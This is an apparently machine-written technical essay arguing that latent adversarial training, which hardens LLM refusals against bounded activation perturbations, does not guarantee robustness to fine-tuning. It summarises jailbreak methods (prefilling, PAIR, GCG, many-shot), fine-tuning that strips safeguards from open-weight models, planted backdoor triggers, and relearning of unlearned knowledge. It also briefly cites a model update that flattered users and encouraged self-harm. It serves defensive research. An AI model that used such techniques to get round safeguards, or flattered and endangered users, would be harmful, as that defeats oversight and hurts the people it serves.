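# Why robustness to bounded activation perturbations does not imply robustness to fine-tuning

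## Changing a model's activations and changing its weights

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making a large language model's safety behaviour more robust. During training, an adversarial algorithm shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer, and the developer trains the model to behave as wanted despite the shifts. The shifts have a maximum size and occur at places in the model that the developer chooses. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the parameters it uses to compute its activations. Here, someone other than the developer does it, such as a company adapting the model to its own documents or a person trying to remove its safeguards.

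In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models in this way. They wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They posted trained models online for anyone to download. Such a model kept refusing while an adversary perturbed its activations, but is that any evidence that it will still refuse after someone changes its weights by fine-tuning it?

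A model's weights affect its answers only through the activations they produce, so a model that tolerates shifts in its activations might also tolerate the weight changes that cause them. Sheshadri and colleagues also reported that their method made deliberately removed knowledge harder to train back in. However, the adversary in training could only make perturbations of limited size at a few fixed places in the model, and a person fine-tuning the model has neither restriction.

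### Blocks, activations and weights

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, which have the same layout but different parameters. Each block has two parts. Attention moves information to each token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

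Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth in the model it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the earlier blocks have added. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of block number l in two lines:

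Z′ₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(Norm(Zₗ₋₁))

Zₗ = Z′ₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(Z′ₗ))

Here Zₗ is a table with one row per token, and Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. Each row of Zₗ is an activation, the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token for a given prompt. The weights are the model's stored parameters, which are in matrices inside Attnₗ and MLPₗ and are the same for every prompt.

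A model computes its activations anew each time it runs, so changing them during one run leaves the model itself unchanged for the next prompt. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the activation after block 16 of a 32-block model, at the last token of a prompt. This changes the input to blocks 17 to 32 at that token, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. The computation in blocks 1 to 16 at that token is unaffected, as are the activations at earlier tokens in every layer.

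The researcher can instead change a weight matrix in block 16. The model uses that matrix at every token of every prompt and of its own answer, and the change lasts until someone trains or edits it away. Changing a single number in the matrix can therefore affect how the model processes a harmful request, a recipe and a page of French grammar, though by different amounts.

There is some evidence that changing activations and changing weights also identify different parts of a model as the source of a behaviour. Researchers often look for that source by copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the behaviour returns. Sun and colleagues point out that a component can seem decisive on this test because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the parameters behind the behaviour lie elsewhere. They held the prompt fixed and copied weights, a piece at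 a time, from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. The pieces that seemed to be the source of instruction following were in shallow layers, the components that collected and routed the signal were in the middle layers, and those that turned it into text were in later layers. This is one behaviour in one study, and refusal may be laid out differently. Still, the layer where a behaviour shows up most clearly may not be the layer where changing the weights would alter it.

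### Fine-tuning, in full and by LoRA

Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights and a set of example texts. For each example, the training software computes the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It then computes the gradient, which gives how fast that probability would rise or fall as each weight changes, and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the probability. This is one step, and the software repeats it with the next few examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a move from the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the sum of all the small moves. In full fine-tuning, ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, about 175 billion for GPT-3. The paper's objective has no term that keeps ΔΦ near zero, so how far the weights move depends on the examples, the step size and the number of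 steps.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, LoRA for short, as a cheaper way. They freeze each chosen weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they build as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. GPT-3 has 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrices, with about 151 million entries each. With a rank of 4, A and B together have 98,304 entries, roughly 1,500 times fewer. For an input vector x, the layer outputs W₀x + BAx, which is the old output plus a correction.

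For example, let A be the single row (1, 0) and B the single column (0, 2), so that the rank is 1. For the input x = (3, 1), Ax is 3 and the correction BAx is (0, 6). For x = (0, 5), Ax is 0 and the correction is zero. The same weight change therefore has a different effect on the output depending on the input. Low rank limits the directions the correction can take, in this case to multiples of (0, 2), but it doesn't limit the correction's length, since doubling B doubles the correction.

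After training, whoever ran it can add BA to W₀ and store the sum. The result is an ordinary model of the same size and speed as the original, with no separate part that someone could detect and switch off. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, but the method doesn't depend on that choice, and they note that applying it to all the matrices and raising the rank roughly recovers full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore a restricted form of full fine-tuning, and a test that uses LoRA alone covers only some of the weight changes available to someone with enough memory for the full version.

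### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers use more than one method to keep harmful content out of a model's answers, and a fine-tuner has to do something different to undo each one.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues used, each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a compliant answer, and the training objective pushes the model toward the refusal and away from the compliant answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual way of strengthening this, adversarial training, in which developers construct jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. Developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so attackers keep finding prompts that the developers had not thought of. LAT is an attempt to avoid this limitation by letting the adversary change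 the model's activations, so nobody has to write the attack in words.

Refusal training does not aim to remove knowledge from a model. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still hold the explanation in its weights, in which case a fine-tuner only has to change how it responds. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested for such knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly. They then applied eight unlearning methods to it, and the best version from each scored between 24 and 32 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

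A score near chance can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it in response to such questions. Sheshadri and colleagues argued from earlier work that ordinary fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. Relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge through fine-tuning, gives a way to check. If a short training run on a little data restores most of the lost score, the knowledge probably remained, because the model can hardly have learned the whole subject again in that time.

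Both safeguards must also preserve the model's other abilities. Researchers call performance on ordinary tasks utility and usually measure it with a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects. Without this check, they would mistake a model that had become incoherent for a safe one.

### Threat models and the norm ball

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the model is robust to. The standard account of threat models comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, because an attacker with no limits can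 always defeat it.

The most common limit on an adversary's capabilities is a limit on distance. The adversary may add a vector of length at most ε, the perturbation bound, to what the model receives. Length here usually means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The adversary can therefore reach any point in a ball of radius ε around the starting point.

Carlini and colleagues use an ε of 1.5 in one of their illustrations. That bound allows the vector (0.6, 0.8, 1.0), whose squares add up to 2, giving a length of about 1.41. It excludes (1, 1, 1), whose length is about 1.73. The bound is less intuitive for vectors with many entries. A vector with 4,096 entries of 0.03 has a length of 64 × 0.03 = 1.92, which exceeds the bound even though each entry looks like a small change.

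Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to stay within the stated bound. If a defence is claimed to withstand perturbations up to 1.5 in L2 norm, another kind of attack may be valuable research, but it "is not a break of the defense". Similarly, a successful fine-tuning run would not refute a claim that concerned only jailbreaks, though it would refute a broader claim that covered changes to the weights. Carlini and colleagues give flipping bits in a network's weights as an example of what an unconstrained attacker might do, and they place this outside the scope of the defences they discuss.

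They add that robustness within a norm ball does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, whereas failure within the ball almost certainly implies failure under them. That warning concerns inputs, mainly images. It does not settle what follows when the ball surrounds an activation and the realistic threat is fine-tuning, since changing the weights is not simply a larger perturbation of the same kind.

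### Who can change what

Most people use a language model through a chat window or a programming interface, where they can supply only a prompt. They can produce only the activations that the unchanged weights compute from some piece of text. The developer can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its example of a repair that is possible only while the developer holds the sole copy of the model.

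Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the changed model without ever holding its weights. The customer's data still sets the direction in which the weights change. The provider can screen that data, restrict the training or repair the model afterwards, but screening can fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well safeguards withstand such changes, lists several studies in which researchers got harmful training past a provider's data checks. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

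Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on any data for any length of time, change its activations directly without the bound ε, remove any filters that came with it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall the copies. The same is true of a closed model whose weights are stolen or leaked. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at over 3 million a month. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a provider that controls access to the model, as Hossain and colleagues point out. A downloaded model therefore keeps only the protection that the developer trained into its weights, for example with LAT.

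The adversary in LAT does not match any of these people. A user who can only enter prompts cannot add an arbitrary vector to an activation, and someone who holds the weights has no reason to keep their changes within ε. LAT uses the bounded adversary during training as a stand-in for attacks that the developer cannot list in advance.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model to a harmless task and weakens its refusals in the process. They count a model as successfully tampered with when it complies with more unsafe prompts and keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they accept a relative loss of at most 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, robustness to fine-tuning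 is a matter of degree, and the useful measures are how many steps and examples it takes to restore the unwanted behaviour and how much utility the model loses.

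## What latent adversarial training protects a model against

The objective and settings of latent adversarial training determine its threat model, meaning which activations the adversary can change, on which prompts, by how much, and how thoroughly it searches.

### The training objective

To write the objective, researchers split the model into two functions at some layer. The function f turns a prompt x into activations at that layer, and g turns those activations into probabilities for the answer, so the whole model is g(f(x)). If the split comes after block 16 of a 32-block model, f contains blocks 1 to 16 and g contains blocks 17 to 32.

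Ordinary adversarial training alters x, the input to f. LAT alters f(x), the input to g. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, an earlier paper than the one on open-weight models, write the objective as:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a training prompt and yᵢ is the answer the developer wants. L is the loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to yᵢ. The adversary adds a perturbation δᵢ to the activations, and the length of δᵢ may not exceed the bound ε.

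The formula contains an inner and an outer problem. In the inner problem, the adversary searches for the δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. In the outer problem, the training software holds that δ fixed and updates the weights slightly to lower the loss. The adversary then searches again on the next batch of prompts, against the updated weights.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large language model, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The algorithm computes how the loss would change with each entry of δ and moves δ a little in the most damaging direction. If δ is then longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to length ε, which is the projection. For example, if ε is 2, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). After some number of these steps, training uses the resulting δ. That δ is usually damaging,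 but the ball may contain a worse one that the search missed. LAT therefore trains a model against the perturbations that the search finds and does not guarantee robustness to the others in the ball.

The adversary in this formula is untargeted. Anything that lowers the probability of the wanted answer counts as success, even if the model produces nonsense instead. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary, which pushes the model toward a particular unwanted answer. Each of their harmful requests came with a refusal c and a compliant answer r, and the two sides had mirror-image losses:

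attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Both probabilities are computed from the perturbed activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the compliant answer 0.05. With natural logarithms, the attack loss is about 5.3 and the defence loss about 0.16. The adversary then finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.3 for the refusal and 0.6 for the compliant answer. The attack loss falls to about 0.87 and the defence loss rises to about 2.1, so the next weight update pushes the model strongly toward refusing even with that perturbation in place. This is not strictly a single min-max problem, because the adversary and the model minimise different losses, but training still alternates between them in the same way.

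Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries on Llama 3. The untargeted version did less damage to general ability. Its protection was similar or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against two of the six attacks tested.

Their objective also has a term that keeps the model useful on harmless requests. For Llama 2, this term rewarded helpful answers, and for Llama 3, it penalised any departure from the original model's predictions. The term does not include the adversary, so the model never has to behave well on a harmless prompt while its activations are perturbed.

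### The perturbations in the jailbreak experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary perturb the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32-block models. They optimised the four perturbations jointly, each with its own L2 norm limit. They had found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and chose four layers spread through the network as a rule of thumb. For a separate experiment on backdoors, they used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

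A perturbation at layer 8 also changes the activations at later layers, but only in ways that the model's blocks can produce from a bounded change at layer 8. The adversary cannot add an arbitrary vector at layer 12.

The adversary also perturbed activations only at the prompt's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that this was practical because the adversary and the model train on different answers to the same prompt, so the positions after the prompt hold different text for each. They generated the prompts, all harmful requests, with another language model, then filtered them by length and selected a varied subset. Any effect of the training on other requests comes from generalising from these.

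Sheshadri and colleagues trained the jailbreak models with both LAT and embedding-space adversarial training, in which the adversary shifts the tokens' vectors before the first block. The models therefore trained against changes to the embeddings as well as at the four layers, which makes it harder to tell what LAT contributed by itself.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying a range of values in each experiment, but neither their paper nor the README published with their code reports the values they selected. A reader who measures how far a fine-tuning run shifts the activations at layer 16 therefore cannot compare the result with a published bound.

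They also don't specify whether the limit applies to each token separately. Their formula puts a single norm on the whole perturbation for a prompt, which suggests that all its tokens share one limit, but the notation is loose enough to allow the other reading. On a prompt of 100 tokens, a limit of ε per token permits a total norm of √100 × ε, or 10ε. A shared limit permits a total of only ε, though the adversary may apply all of it to one token.

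Even a known ε would be hard to interpret, because a ball allows the same distance in every direction, while activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the activations at some layer typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A shift of 2 is small along the first but twenty times the usual variation along the second. Sheshadri and colleagues call the plain ball "arguably unnatural" for this reason. In one unlearning experiment, they rescaled the directions by how much the activations vary along them before applying the limit. The unlearning was weaker than with the plain ball, but the model lost less of its general ability.

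Casper and colleagues had tried a similar correction in their 2024 paper and found no clear difference in results. They concluded that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. The right size also depends on the layer. In the experiments on unlearning dangerous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking one layer earlier required a smaller ε, because with a larger one the adversary stopped the unlearning from working at all.

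Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations in each batch to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed values. If the unperturbed values ran from −4 to 6, a perturbation that would have pushed an entry to 9 left it at 6. They did this to keep the adversary from moving activations into regions unrelated to the model's normal operation. Training therefore covers only activations that are both within ε of the originals and within the batch's unperturbed range. Sheshadri and colleagues do not mention clipping.

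### From image classifiers to unforeseen failures

Researchers perturbed the intermediate activations of image classifiers before anyone tried it on large language models. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) took networks already adversarially trained on input images, cut each one at a series of layers, and attacked the part after the cut. That part was less robust than the whole network, and the weakness generally grew with depth, though robustness recovered somewhat in the last layers. A network could therefore withstand small changes to its input and still fail under small changes to its intermediate activations.

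The argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch a change in its input. If f stretches changes by at most 2 and g by at most 3, the whole network g(f(x)) stretches them by at most 6. The network is therefore stable if both parts are, but it can also be stable when g is not, because g may be very sensitive to changes that f never produces from the inputs in question.

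Kumari and colleagues then trained the networks further, attacking the input and one intermediate layer together, and called this latent adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, these networks were 53.8 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 47.1 per cent for networks given the same amount of extra training with input attacks alone. Random noise at the intermediate layer gave no benefit. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly for CIFAR-10 and fell by about two points on a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

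They set the bound differently from later work on language models. They attacked the input images, measured how far the activations at the chosen layer moved, and made ε proportional to the average distance, so the bound was tied directly to the attack they wanted to withstand. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues set their bound from the shifts that fine-tuning causes.

People concerned with the safety of advanced AI proposed the same technique for a different reason. Casper and colleagues credit posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Adam Jermyn in 2022. The worry was that a model might behave well on every input its developers can think of but badly on one they cannot construct, such as a valid solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. An adversary that works on activations could find the internal signal that the solution would set off and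 switch it on without having the solution. Developers could then train the model not to misbehave even when the signal is present.

Such an adversary needs limits, because unlimited changes to the last layer's activations would let it make any model output any word. Researchers can bound the size of its perturbations, keep them out of the final layers, or restrict them to a small share of the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on the size bound and let their adversary perturb activations as late as layer 30 of 32.

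Casper and colleagues applied latent adversarial training in 2024. They wanted models that hold up when conditions after release differ from those in development in ways that nobody predicted, and they list hidden triggers, jailbreaks, new kinds of attack and rare events as examples. Their stated threat is "not an attacker that has access to the latent space", that is, to the activations. The adversary used in training can create some activations that no prompt could produce. They regard this as an advantage, since the adversary may find failures that a search through prompts would miss. Fine-tuning is not on their list, although they note elsewhere that a small amount of it can bring out capabilities that a model normally does not show.

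They first planted trojans in each model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then trained the models on data without the triggers, comparing LAT at a single layer with adversarial training on the input or on the embeddings. In image classification, LAT consistently gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In text classification, its advantage was about 1 per cent on their combined measure.

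The text-generation results, on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, were less consistent. LAT removed the same trojans better than training against embedding attacks did when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another. Under some settings, every method, including LAT, strengthened a trojan. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

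### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not. They compared three versions of Llama 3: the original chat model, the same model after additional refusal training, and a model that had refusal training with perturbations at both the embeddings and the four layers. They attacked each model with harmful requests in six ways and used a language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. The scores below are the proportion of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs for the two retrained models.

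| Attack on Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR (another language model rewrites the request) | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt (automated search for text to add) | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
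| GCG (automated search, by a stronger method) | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot (a long run of examples) with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 0.488 to 0.068. Refusal training without perturbations accounts for most of that drop, and adding the perturbations roughly halved the remaining success rate. The perturbations mattered more against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable.

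We cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from LAT, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not report a Llama 3 model trained with only the embedding attacks. They did report one for Llama 2, and it was nearly as robust as the model trained with LAT as well. Prefilling succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time without LAT and 2.9 per cent with it, and PAIR succeeded 3.0 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On this evidence, LAT gave at most a modest improvement over a simpler method that perturbs only the embeddings.

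LAT also reduced utility only modestly. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 0.638 to 0.613, whereas refusal training alone left it at 0.639. The model still complied with 99.8 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style. Llama 2's MMLU score fell by one point, and its score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational answers, fell from 0.633 to 0.586. LAT used nine times as much computation as refusal training, while a rival method that trains against automatically generated jailbreaks used more than 6,500 times as much.

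The absolute success rates are uncertain. After reading the answers, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers the judge marked as harmful were not. A second automatic judge counted many more attacks as successful but ranked the methods in a similar order. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually found prompts that still got harmful answers from the LAT model. All their experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

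### Removing a behaviour or suppressing it

The expectation that LAT helps against fine-tuning rests on the hypothesis that it does more than make a model refuse under bounded perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses capabilities, while LAT changes the model more deeply. Activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so an adversary that perturbs them may directly activate the circuitry behind a harmful behaviour, meaning the particular weights and computations that produce it. Training against that adversary may then remove the circuitry.

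If the circuitry were gone, fine-tuning would have to rebuild it, which should take more data and steps than changing how the model responds.

Their backdoor experiment is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis. They took five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger that made the model answer harmfully, and trained each to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, never showing it the trigger. They then gave the models prompts containing the trigger and used a separate model to score the answers for safety, where higher is better. The original models scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Ordinary preference training left much of the hidden behaviour in place, with scores from −12.7 to −1.3 and one model slightly worse than before. With LAT added, all five scored between 0.0 and 2.8, and MMLU was less than a point lower than with preference training alone.

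That result is consistent with LAT removing the harmful circuitry, but also with LAT leaving it in place and teaching the model a stronger response that overrides it across a wider range of activations. The defence loss falls whenever the model gives the harmless answer more probability under perturbation, and no term in it favours removal over overriding. Either would produce a model that resists jailbreaks and ignores a trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. In their relearning test, LAT slowed the return of unlearned knowledge but did not prevent it, which suggests that LAT did not completely remove that knowledge.

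*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares LAT with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with embedding attacks. It examines the refusal direction, which researchers find by contrasting a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The paper presents LAT as reorganising how the model represents refusal, whereas a shallower method would change only the surface pattern of its answers. This may help to explain the jailbreak results, but it is not evidence that LAT removes the harmful capability.

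The hypothesis remains open, so it cannot support a claim of robustness to fine-tuning. Claims about what LAT protects against can rest only on the conditions the model met in training and on whatever researchers have measured beyond them. Jailbreak prompts are outside those training conditions, and the evidence that LAT helps against them comes from testing. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their jailbreak models under the following conditions.

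| | Covered by the training | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the model | Embeddings, and the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Vectors added at any other layer |
| Tokens | Those of the prompt | Those of the model's answer |
| Prompts | Harmful requests in the training set | Harmless requests, and harmful ones outside the set |
| Size | Up to ε at each trained layer | Anything larger |
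| Search | Perturbations that projected gradient descent found, aimed at a compliant answer | Worse perturbations that the search missed |
| Weights | The model's own weights at each training step | Weights that someone else changes afterwards |

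## Rewriting a weight change as a change in activations

A weight change affects a model's answer only through its activations. So for each prompt, there are vectors that would produce the fine-tuned model's answer if added to the original model's activations. If LAT made the original model robust to those vectors, its protection carries over to the fine-tuned model.

### One added vector per block

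Let h(k) be the residual stream after block k, as a table with one row per token, and let h(0) be the embeddings, the tokens' vectors before the first block. Let F(h; θ) be everything that a block with weights θ adds to the stream when its input is h, from attention and MLP together. Each block has its own F and θ, but the formulas below leave out the block's number to stay short. The original model computes:

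h(k+1) = h(k) + F(h(k); θ)

Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′. On the same text, the fine-tuned model computes different activations, h′:

h′(k+1) = h′(k) + F(h′(k); θ′)

If the original block had received h′(k), it would have added F(h′(k); θ). Adding and subtracting that term gives:

h′(k+1) = h′(k) + F(h′(k); θ) + e(k)

e(k) = F(h′(k); θ′) − F(h′(k); θ)

The first two terms on the right are the original block applied to h′(k). The fine-tuned model therefore produces the same activations as the original blocks with a vector e(k) added after each block, at each token. This is exact for weight changes of any size, from LoRA or full fine-tuning. Both models have to process the same text, so if the fine-tuned model writes a new answer, the original model has to process that answer too.

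For example, take a model whose activation is a single number and whose three blocks add 0.5, 0.5 and 1 times their input. Starting from an embedding of 10, it computes 15, 22.5 and 45. Fine-tuning changes the first multiplier to 0.6 and the second to 0.4, so the model now computes 16, 22.4 and 44.8. To get the same activations from the original blocks, we add 6 − 5 = 1 after the first block, 0.4 × 16 − 0.5 × 16 = −1.6 after the second, and zero after the third, which fine-tuning did not change. The activations are then 10 + 5 + 1 = 16, 16 + 8 − 1.6 = 22.4 and 22.4 + 22.4 = 44.8.

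Several papers rewrite a weight change in a single layer as a change in activations. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear layer that takes an input h and outputs Wh + b, where the bias b is a vector that doesn't depend on h. Changing W by ΔW and b by Δb adds ΔW·h + Δb to the output. With LoRA, the added vector varies with the input, whereas changing only the bias adds the same Δb every time. Researchers call such a constant added vector a steering vector.

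Xu and colleagues also applied all three kinds of change to one layer in each of two models, with 9 and 7 billion weights, and scaled the changes up. The tendency toward the target behaviour rose in proportion to the scale at first and then levelled off, while the ability to produce a sensible answer was highest near zero change. The curves had much the same shape for all three kinds of change, which supports treating weight changes and activation changes as one family, at least within a single layer.

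Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, used the single-layer formula to explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training. They wrote an attention module's output after fine-tuning as the original output plus a drift, equal to the weight change multiplied by the module's input x. Their formula uses the same x before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning also changes earlier blocks, x changes too, which is why both terms of e(k) use h′(k).

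Where the vector is added also matters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input. The two had the same form except for one term, which came from the MLP's last matrix. A shift in the input could not account for that term, but a vector added to the output could.

### Grouping the vectors by trained layer

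The adversary in LAT adds a vector after only some blocks. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, it does so at four trained layers out of 32. Comparing fine-tuning with that adversary requires combining the e(k) between one trained layer and the next into a single vector.

Let Rᵢ stand for the original blocks between trained layer i−1 and trained layer i, run in order. The induced shift at trained layer i is:

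a(i) = h′ at trained layer i − Rᵢ(h′ at trained layer i−1)

The activation change at a trained layer is the fine-tuned activation minus what the original blocks would produce from the fine-tuned activation at the previous trained layer. For the first trained layer, R₁ starts from the original embeddings.

Adding these shifts to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned run. At the first trained layer, the original model produces R₁(h(0)), and adding a(1) gives the fine-tuned activation by definition. Running the original blocks from there gives R₂ of that activation, and adding a(2) gives the fine-tuned activation at the second trained layer. The same step repeats up to the last trained layer. The two runs can still differ between trained layers, but these differences don't carry past the next trained layer, because each block's input is only the output of the block before it.

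No shift can be added after the last trained layer, so the fine-tuned run is the original run with a(i) added at each trained layer, plus whatever fine-tuning changed after the last one. If layer 8 means the output of block 8, then in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak models, a(1) includes all changes to blocks 1 to 8, a(2) those to blocks 9 to 16, a(3) those to blocks 17 to 24, and a(4) those to blocks 25 to 30. None of them includes changes to blocks 31 and 32 or to the output matrix.

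Suppose the trained layers in the three-block example come after the second and third blocks. The first two original blocks take 10 to 22.5 and the fine-tuned ones take it to 22.4, so a(1) is −0.1. The second block turns the 1 added in the first block into 1.5 before adding −1.6, so a(1) differs from the sum of 1 and −1.6. Changes in different blocks can therefore nearly cancel or reinforce each other before they reach a trained layer.

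The induced shift also differs from the plain difference between the two models' activations, which Adila and colleagues use as the ideal target for an activation change at a given layer. The two quantities are equal at the first trained layer. At the second, the plain difference in the example is 44.8 − 45 = −0.2, but the induced shift is zero because the −0.2 is just the earlier shift, doubled by another block. Comparing plain differences with the bounds used in LAT would therefore count the effect of early weight changes again at every later trained layer.

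### When robustness carries over

Suppose LAT has taught a model to refuse a harmful prompt under perturbation, and someone then fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned model will still refuse that prompt if all of the following hold:

- The induced shift at every trained layer is no longer than the bound ε for that layer, under the norm used in training.
- The shifts are zero at every token of the answer, so that they occur only at the prompt's tokens.
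- Fine-tuning changed nothing after the last trained layer.
- The prompt resembles the training prompts closely enough for the model's robustness to extend to it.
- Training reached a low loss at the true worst perturbation within the bounds, and not only at the perturbations that the search found.

Let M be the highest loss an adversary can cause on this prompt by adding vectors within the bounds to the original model's activations at the prompt's tokens. If the induced shifts are within the bounds and occur only at those tokens, the adversary could have chosen them. If nothing changed after the last trained layer, adding these shifts to the original model gives exactly the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and so the same loss. The fine-tuned model's loss is therefore at most M. The last two conditions make M small.

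The defence loss in Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training is the sum of −log P(c), where c is the refusal, and −log(1 − P(r)), where r is the compliant answer. Neither term can be negative, so an upper bound M on the loss also limits both probabilities. If M is 0.1, then P(c) is at least e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and P(r) is at most about 0.10.

These numbers make the guarantee look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, c is a single text, while a real model spreads its probability over many ways of refusing, so the loss on any one wording will usually be much higher than 0.1. Second, training lowers the average loss over many prompts, not the loss on each one. If the average worst-case loss were 0.1, up to a tenth of the prompts could still have a loss of 1 or more, and for those prompts the proof's lower bound on the refusal probability would be about 0.37 or less.

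The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A fine-tuned model that violates one of them may still refuse, and a small violation may make little difference, because the loss changes smoothly with the activations. However, LAT did nothing to keep the change in loss small outside the conditions it trained under. Some conditions are also hard to meet. The model uses its changed weights at the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's, so ordinary fine-tuning will almost always change the answer's activations at least slightly. The condition on the search can fail before anyone fine-tunes the model.

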